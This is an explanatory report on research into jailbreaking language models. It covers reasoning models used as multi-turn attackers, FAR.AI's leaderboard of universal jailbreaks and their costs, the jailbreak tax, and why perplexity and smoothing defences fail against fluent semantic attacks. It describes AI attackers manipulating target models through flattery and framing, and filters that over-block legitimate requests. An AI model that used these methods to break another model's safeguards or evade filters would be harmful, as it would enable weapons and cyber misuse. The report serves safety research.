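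Each attacker got one written instruction at the start, which contained the request to pursue, a note that the conversation would have several turns, and general advice on persuasion and dealing with refusals. The attacker and the target then talked for ten turns. The attacker planned its messages in a chain of thought that the target couldn't see. The target saw the whole conversation so far, so the attacker could start with something harmless and build on the answers. In PAIR, by contrast, the target sees only the latest version of a single prompt.

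Every attacker pursued every request with every target, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three judge models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for harm, and the researchers averaged the scores. Only a 5 counted as a success. The researchers reserved it for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, so a reply could break a developer's policy without counting.

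### What the 97.14% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues report that the method succeeded on 68 of 70 requests. They tried each request in 36 conversations, which together contained 360 replies, and counted it as a success if at least one reply received the top score.

The share of conversations that succeeded must be much lower. Across the four attackers, 183 of the 280 combinations of attacker and request worked on at least one target. If all 183 had worked on all nine targets, 65% of conversations would have succeeded. The true share is lower still, because attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet worked for only two requests.

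The gap is even wider for single replies. In the study's preprint, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) report that 3.1% of the outputs they examined from Gemini 2.5 Flash got the top score. Gemini's success rate by request, however, was 71%, both as an attacker and as a target.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat "aggregation", the step that turns individual verdicts into an overall rate, as part of the definition of what a study measures. The headline rate here combines results across different targets as well as repeated attempts, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, could alone account for 63 of the 68 successful requests. The website Failure-First nevertheless cites the rate in arguing that even well-aligned models are vulnerable to this kind of attack.

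### Strong and weak models

The attackers differed a great deal:

| Attacker | Requests that worked on at least one target | Average harm score per reply | Refusals by targets, out of 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90.0%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.1%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.4%) | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.9%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

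Qwen3 235B often revealed its plans to the target, although it had been instructed not to. Sometimes it mistook its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Once DeepSeek-R1 had a harmful answer, it tended to stop the attack and either refuse on ethical grounds or summarise what the target had written. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which helps explain why it had the highest average score without succeeding on the most requests.

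The targets differed even more. The main text of the article gives figures for seven of the nine:

| Target | Requests that worked for at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 (90.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.4%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 (71.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 (61.4%) |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 (34.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 (32.9%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

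With only 70 requests, small differences between models could be due to chance. The preprint's 95% confidence intervals for o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B overlap almost completely. The interval for Claude 4 Sonnet runs from 0.8% to 9.8% and the one for DeepSeek-V3 from 80.8% to 95.1%, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain that difference. The intervals assume that the 70 requests are a fair sample of harmful requests. The researchers generated the requests with Grok 3 and checked them by hand, because they found too many redundant or nonsensical items in existing benchmarks.

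### Whether the judges inflated the result

The headline success rate is sensitive to false positives because it counts a request as a success if any of its 360 replies gets the top score. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of wrongly getting that score from the judges, about 97% of requests would have counted as successes without any real jailbreak.

The result for Claude 4 Sonnet is good evidence against this. It gave 40 replies to each request, so false alarms at that rate would have made about 23 requests look successful, but the judges found two. False alarms may still have been more common with other targets. About half of Claude's replies were refusals, which are easy to score, and the permissive models wrote more of the doubtful answers that automated judges tend to get wrong.

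Hagendorff and colleagues also scored 100 random replies themselves. Their average scores agreed closely with the judges', with an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement. But if the 3.1% figure is typical, the sample would include only about three top-scoring replies, too few to check the scores that determine the success rate. The judges agreed with one another only moderately when the researchers treated the scores as separate categories. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they scored some of their own replies.

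The results also depended on the scale. When the researchers rescored the Gemini outputs on a more lenient scale from another study, the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%, so their own threshold was fairly strict. However, they checked only some of the answers for accuracy by hand and could not run all of the harmful code that targets wrote, so a top score means only that an answer looked usable to the judges.

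### Whether reasoning was necessary

Two control experiments tested what made the attacks work. In the first, the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 again did worst, but it gave answers with the top harm score to only about 4% of the requests, and the average harm score across all targets was below 0.5. The success rates are not a fair comparison because the direct requests got far fewer attempts than the conversations. But the average score per reply does not grow with the number of attempts, and it was more than three times as high in the conversations led by DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

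The second control used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker. It received the same instruction but only a random subset of the requests. Four of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The 900 replies correspond to ten requests, and the four top-scoring replies could each have answered a different request, which would be a success rate of 40% by the study's own definition. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, had an average harm score of 0.89, well below DeepSeek-R1's but above the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. Reasoning probably helps, but on this evidence it isn't enough, and testing only one attacker without it can't show that it is necessary.

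### Alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for a process in which each new generation of models makes older models less safe, because attackers can use the new models' better reasoning to undermine the older ones' safeguards. The term doesn't imply that the new models themselves behave worse. The researchers contrast this process with the expectation that more capable models will be easier to align, for which they cite OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment.

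The experiment shows that some reasoning models could jailbreak models of their own and earlier generations. It does not show whether attackers improve over time or with capability, because all four were available at the same time and the study did not rank them by capability. The targets' age did not predict their resistance. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in 2025, was the most resistant, but Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, was about as resistant as o4-mini, from 2025. Resistance seems to have depended more on how each developer trained its models.

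A few months before the preprint appeared, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) published a comparison across levels of capability, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, using PAIR and three other attacks that imitate human red-teamers. They first removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that none would refuse to attack. They then recorded, for each of 50 harmful requests, whether any of up to 25 attempts succeeded.

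More capable models were better attackers, and in general they were also harder targets. What predicted success was the gap between the two, which the researchers measured with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

Here a is the attacker's score, t is the target's, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). For a typical target, the fitted relationship was

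logit(success rate) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

If the two models are equally capable, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 73% on the test should succeed on about 72% of requests against a target that scores 50%. If the scores are reversed, the predicted rate falls to about 8%.

These results support part of the alignment regression claim. A deployed model that isn't updated becomes easier to jailbreak as attackers improve, and Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. But new targets improve too, and if they keep pace with attackers, the gap stays the same and so should the success rate. The danger is greatest for older models still in use and for new ones whose safety training has lagged behind their abilities.

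Safety training can also matter more than capability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their test scores, although the Llama 2 models among them had a reputation for refusing harmless requests.

The attackers' scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro predicted their success better than their scores in science and engineering did. The researchers suggest that persuading a model draws on an understanding of people, though they note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. The study also doesn't settle what role reasoning plays in an attacker's success, because the most advanced reasoning models were tested only as targets.

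### What the targets were missing

Each target model in the *Nature Communications* study had a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the researchers added no safety classifier to screen the conversation. The results therefore mainly measure the models' own refusals. A service with separate filters could resist these attacks much better, unless the attacker also learned to get past the filters.

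Hagendorff and colleagues tested one simple defence. They attached a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for or led towards harmful behaviour. Against DeepSeek-R1, on ten of the requests, the average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86, though five of 900 replies still got the top harm score.

The reminder addresses a real weakness of the targets, which may judge each message on its own and miss where the conversation is going. But if the five top-scoring replies each answered a different request, half of the ten requests still succeeded at least once. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder made the targets refuse harmless requests, and the attacker had no chance to adapt its instruction to the defence.

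They also suggest having other models screen the replies, as their judges did. A filter that blocked every reply with the top score would by definition have stopped every success in the study. They expected such screening to require too much computation and slow the service too much in practice.

### Who could carry out such an attack

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. Earlier attackers needed either skilled prompt writers or an elaborate automated search. With this method, an attacker needs access to one capable reasoning model and a suitable instruction.

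The instruction took some skill to produce. The researchers refined it through extensive testing beforehand, and the attackers did not seem able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The attackers' persuasive approaches also largely matched those in the instruction. The attack therefore still requires expertise, but only once, because anyone with the finished instruction can run it against many targets.

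The study supports the argument about skill better than the one about cost. The researchers didn't compare their attackers with human red-teamers or other automated methods, and they describe their contribution as "conceptual rather than comparative". Developers could make the attack harder by training models to refuse to act as attackers. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did refuse, but only after it had received the harmful answer. This protection is weak for open-weight models, since Panfilov and colleagues removed it from all of their attackers.

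Some later accounts of the experiment add no new evidence. An updated version of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the 97.14% as an overall success rate and says the study revealed alignment regression. The security-testing company Promptfoo catalogues the attack in *Autonomous LLMs Jailbreak Models* and lists 14 models as evaluated in the paper, but the experiment used only 12 of them as attackers or targets. The other two are GPT-4.1, which was only a judge, and Qwen 2.5 32B, which the paper mentions as the attacker in someone else's study.

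All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual rates are of limited use for judging current systems. The basic method is still in use, and developers now build their own automated attackers, as OpenAI did in *GPT-Red* (2026).

### Automated, but written in plain language

The experiment is hard to classify as either an automated or a human-style attack. A program chose every message and revised its approach after every reply, as in an automated search, but a person could have written any of the messages. According to labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 85% of the messages used flattery or tried to build rapport, and about two thirds presented the request as education or research.

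The survey calls this kind of attack "reasoning-guided semantic search", in contrast to searches over tokens. By that description it is a hybrid attack, because automation selects and combines techniques that work through meaning. But unlike the programs in most automated searches, the attackers here received no scores. They based each new message on the target's reply, much as a human red-teamer would. A defence that looks for unnatural text would therefore have little to detect.

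## Random search and expert guidance compared on four frontier models

In the summer of 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. Hundreds worked reliably on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Other testers have found reliable jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol.

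### The attacker FAR.AI had in mind

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assume an attacker with ordinary paid access to a model who uses techniques that anyone can find. If one company's safeguards hold, this attacker can try another company's model, so the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest capable model.

The attacks were static, meaning that the attacker sent a prepared message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and never adjusted the attack to the model's behaviour. This excludes searches like GCG and free conversations like the ones Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers held. Timm and colleagues left such methods out because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore tests for a minimum level of security, which FAR.AI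 has written up as a proposed standard.

The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful aim, and the other half asked for technical information that has little legitimate use. Two outside specialists rated each technical request. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industry.

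The researchers sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times, with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repetition alone got most requests past the old Llama 2 model, but it rarely worked on these four.

### When a jailbreak counts as universal

A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain, or 54 out of 72. Running every candidate on every request would have been very expensive, so the researchers tested in three stages. A candidate first had to work on half of a sample of eight requests in the domain, and then on half of 24 new ones. The researchers then tested only the candidates that passed both stages on all 72 requests.

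GPT-5.4 mini scored the responses on three scales: how fully the model complied, how relevant the response was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success only if it passed on all three. FAR.AI's red-teamers also labelled 600 responses by hand. Measured against those labels, the judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

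The false alarms matter much less here than in studies that count a request as successful if any of many attempts works. At the judge's false-alarm rate, a useless candidate would get one or two false successes in 72, far below the 54 needed to pass. The misses are a bigger problem. If the judge missed the same share of every candidate's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the test. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67% on average.

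The misses are probably not spread so evenly, since ten biological jailbreaks passed the test on an older Grok model. But the true counts are likely higher than the published ones, and a count of zero is weaker evidence for biology than for cyberattacks, where the judge missed only 11%. This is less of a worry for the Claude and GPT models, because the red-teamers labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no real successes among them.

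### What the expert added

Both sets of jailbreaks drew on the same 67 techniques, which FAR.AI had mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. There are more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. The random search sampled 1,000 combinations, regardless of how likely they were to work. A single red-teamer chose the other 500 from experience, without tailoring them to any model or domain. "Expert guidance" here means the red-teamer's existing knowledge, not adjusting attacks in response to the models' replies.

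| Model | Random search: universal jailbreaks out of 1,000 | Expert guidance: universal jailbreaks out of 500 | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert found about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did in Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from half as many candidates. Per candidate, expert guidance was therefore about 12 times as productive on Grok and 26 times as productive on Gemini. Random search tried an average of 56 candidates for each universal jailbreak it found in Gemini, while the expert needed about two.

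The red-teamer reused a small number of effective techniques, so many of the 385 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 are similar and do not represent separate weaknesses. The red-teamer's jailbreaks were still more versatile than those found by random search, with more of them working in three or more domains.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the expert's candidates nearly always did well in the domains where the random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93). The design makes this result likely, though, because both strategies drew on the same techniques and the expert could not invent a different kind of attack. The study also used only one expert, and another might have chosen better or worse.

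For these two models, then, an attacker with the right software did not need expertise, and expertise mainly saved time. On the two stronger models, expert guidance also raised the average success rate, but not enough to produce a universal jailbreak.

### Where the filters were

The plain requests also give some idea of why the models differed. All four services sometimes blocked a request before the model had generated anything:

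| Service | Biology | Chemistry | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–100% | 0–3% | 3–20% | 6–11% | 81–94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 39% | 3–8% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the two kinds of request. Google and SpaceXAI blocked most biology requests but few in most other domains, and biology is the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak of either company's model. The filters seem to have made the difference, but early blocking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's service let most plain chemistry and explosives requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, and no jailbreak worked reliably in those two domains either, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped them.

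The leaderboard doesn't include harmless requests, so a service that blocked every question about biology, including legitimate ones from biologists, would get a perfect score in that domain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but acknowledges that they can also get in the way of legitimate users.

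### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 and $278 are the average amounts FAR.AI spent on running the random search for each universal jailbreak it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the averages differ mostly because the search found fewer universal jailbreaks on Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and ten versions of the same idea are less useful to a searcher than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues made a second estimate to allow for this. It assumes that the attacker tries candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

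cost = c × n × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of an attempt, n is the average number of attempts per candidate, N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both steps. R is at least 1 and rises when the working candidates are near-duplicates.

By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology, where the search found no universal jailbreaks. The figures depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker's procedure. For example, the median for Gemini rises from $393 to $3,300 if the attacker skips the screening step. Grok was the cheapest model to break under all the assumptions the researchers tried.

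FAR.AI publicised lower figures. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest domain, cyberattacks, at $24, which appears to be the simple average again. The second estimate put the price for cyberattacks at $206, the highest of Grok's four vulnerable domains. The statement also described a $58 attack that drew harmful information out of Grok "across every domain we tested", but the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in one domain, and neither strategy found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

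These prices cover only the fees for using the model. They don't include the cost of building FAR.AI's software, which took a team of specialists, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### What it means to find nothing

FAR.AI gives the cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as more than $14,000. This is a calculated lower bound rather than a measured price, because the search found no working candidate for either model. That makes W zero and the cost formula infinite, so the researchers replaced W with the highest value that the failed search could not rule out.

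Suppose a share p of all possible candidates are universal jailbreaks. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is

(1 − p)^1000

which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. After an empty search, one can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three candidates in a thousand work, and this is where the bound on the cost comes from. With more than 100 million possible combinations, however, 0.3% would still be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks.

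The bound is also the same, $14,200, wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any model's safeguards. It bounds average spending, so a lucky attacker could spend less, and it applies only to attackers who try FAR.AI's combinations at random. The failure of the expert's 500 candidates is better evidence for the two strong models' safeguards, because more than three quarters of the same candidates worked on Grok 4.5.

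Neither result covers an attacker who adapts. OpenAI published its system card on 9 July 2026, a few days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported there that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of its testing so far, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them.

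OpenAI gave the institute help that an ordinary attacker would lack: the exact wording of the company's policies, the chain of thought of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), published on 3 August, also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard, evidently doesn't take its zero to mean that the model is secure.

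Results were similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. Neither of FAR.AI's strategies found a universal jailbreak, but the UK institute had developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

Hours of expert work may be a better measure than dollars for well-defended models, since they give a finite figure even where a fixed set of attacks gives none. Xander Davies of the UK institute used this measure in a December 2025 talk. By then the institute had broken every frontier model it had tested, but the time needed had risen for some of them from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes such gains to engineering effort, not to smarter models. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance,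 a weaker link than Panfilov and colleagues found for open-weight models, perhaps because commercial services add safeguards largely unrelated to the model's capability.

### Newer versions and Chinese models

Resistance doesn't necessarily improve from one version to the next. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 about two weeks before Grok 4.5, with the same candidates. The expert's jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, so SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its defences in that domain. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and the random search found more in total. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had already resisted everything. These results apply only to the versions on sale in July 2026, and FAR.AI planned to add new models to the leaderboard as they came out.

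None of the four main models is Chinese, but FAR.AI had tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two months earlier. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that three simple attacks succeeded on 98–100% of the requests in every domain. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to develop or adapt, and one relied on a weakness publicly known from an earlier DeepSeek model.

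These are success rates per request for three chosen attacks, so they are not comparable with the leaderboard's counts. But they show that a model's refusal of direct requests reveals little about how it behaves under attack. Because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is open-weight, DeepSeek can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The leaderboard team used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests and to produce the sample answers used for one of the judge's three scores.

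A model with weak safeguards is useful to an attacker only if it is also capable enough to help. The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits. But Kimi K3 was a less capable attacker than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

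### What a successful jailbreak is worth

FAR.AI's judge checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. A jailbreak could make a model comply but also make it worse at the task, for instance because the prompt is long and confusing. Earlier researchers had measured this loss and called it the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large, a jailbroken frontier model might be no more useful than a weaker model that anyone can download.

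Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) on Claude models at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could compare the model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would, and kept the best score.

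When jailbroken, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking time. Even jailbroken, it scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, did without a jailbreak.

Much of the performance loss in weaker models came from failing to understand the question. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in some kind of code, and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Longer jailbreaks also reduced performance more. Capable models still did somewhat worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning, but almost no worse on recall questions. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that demands the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demands the least. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive, because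 there were just five benchmarks and they also differ in other ways.

An average over 28 jailbreaks probably overstates the protection, since an attacker can choose the one that reduces the model's abilities least. An automated attack the UK institute developed reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

It is less clear how well jailbroken models do on long tasks, which matter most for cyberattacks. In a preliminary experiment on one such task, Zhu and colleagues found an average performance loss of 40% from some of their jailbreaks, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. OpenAI, by contrast, found almost no loss when it ran the best universal jailbreak from its own automated searches on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for agents. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.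 The two results are compatible if most jailbreaks interfere with long tasks but the best ones don't.

With OpenAI's safeguards on, the same jailbreak solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI made further changes. Nearly all of the protection came from blocking the attack rather than from the jailbreak making the model worse at the tasks.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. Their evidence covers only Claude models, and nobody has published the same measurement for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when Struppek and colleagues jailbroke it, so the result doesn't seem limited to one company's models.

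## Plain-language attacks against filters built for machine-made text

Jailbroken models can keep most of their abilities, so developers have good reason to stop an attack before it reaches the model. Many proposed defences of this kind rely on peculiarities of the strings that GCG and similar searches produce. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Aaditya Pratap, Harsh Kasyap and Somanath Tripathy, tested six defences on jailbreaks in ordinary language. None protected the models consistently, and the filter for improbable text flagged no attacks.

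### What the defences look for

GCG's strings look like gibberish, and a program can measure this. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text x, the sum runs over all of them, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter flags any input whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

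For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 attack prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small early language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. A single typo can also raise perplexity sharply. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" 1,045.

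Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and length, since GCG prompts are long and most odd-looking ordinary prompts are short. On test data, the classifier detected 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a filter that scores ten tokens at a time, so that a long normal passage can't hide a short strange one. It caught every GCG prompt, but also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. The researchers considered this far too many to reject and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead. They also changed GCG to search for strings with low perplexity, but it rarely found any that both passed the filter and worked as jailbreaks. The filter therefore looked hard to evade, but an attacker who writes fluent text in the first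 place doesn't have GCG's difficulty.

Other defences make use of how easily GCG's strings break. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of the characters in these strings could cut their success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. Their defence, also called SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, gets the model's response to every copy, and returns a response that agrees with the majority. If each copy has a probability α of not jailbreaking the model, the defence works with probability

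Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to N

where N is the number of copies (an even number here) and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of them. With ten copies, the defence works 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 0.2% of the time if α is 0.1. The vote makes a good defence much better, but it can't help if the edits rarely break the attack.

The edits also lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. The model also had to answer every prompt 20 times.

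Erase-and-check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues' *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), relies on the attack being a separate piece of text that a program can remove. It deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. One version deletes tokens one by one from the end, up to a set limit. If an attacker has added any string no longer than that limit to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened prompts will be the original request. The method is therefore mathematically guaranteed to catch the attack at least as often as the filter would catch the request on its own.

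### What counts as a semantic attack

The audit calls a jailbreak semantic if it meets two conditions:

- It is fluent natural language, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text.
- It contains no compact sequence of tokens whose removal would neutralise it, because the attack lies in what the prompt as a whole says.

An attacker can put a harmful request inside a story written in normal English, which has low perplexity. Deleting the last few lines leaves the story's premise in place, so deletion may never isolate the bare harmful request. Changing a few letters also has little effect, because a model can read a story with typos much as a person can. An attacker can also spread the goal over several messages that each look harmless alone.

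By this definition, a perplexity filter is bound to fail against semantic attacks. The audit adds a test of whether the jailbreaks people actually share fit the definition, and whether the other defences also fail on them. Before looking at the results, the auditors wrote down the assumption about attacks that each defence relies on and the pattern they expected if that assumption was wrong.

### What the audit found

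The auditors collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers, and added some of their own. They ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation, where no company screens the inputs. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify the responses, and three people checked some of the classifications.

Besides the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, they tested three defences that look less directly for strange strings. One is semantic smoothing, which Ji, Hou and colleagues designed to work against fluent attacks as well (*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, 2024). A model rewrites the prompt in several ways, such as correcting its spelling or summarising it, and the defence takes a vote over the responses. Ji and colleagues argue that a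 summary can remove the fictional setting that makes a PAIR prompt work. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and votes over seven such versions. The third defence monitors whole conversations.

Four of the models refused all 100 prompts with no defence at all. A defence could not improve on that, so the comparison depends mostly on the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

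| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5 | 11.0 | 52.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2 | 38.0 | 49.0 |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2 | 20.0 | 43.0 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 |

The auditors tested the perplexity filter at five thresholds, for a total of 3,000 results. It detected no attacks, and 346 of the results were successful jailbreaks. The attacks had lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most ordinary prompts.

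Erase-and-check failed as the auditors had predicted. The success rate was 13.16% whether they deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, even though the largest cut removed 198 tokens on average. The shortened versions of each prompt were either all safe or all unsafe. They were all unsafe in 283 of 1,800 results, including 91 successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. These results don't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which covers only an added string of limited length.

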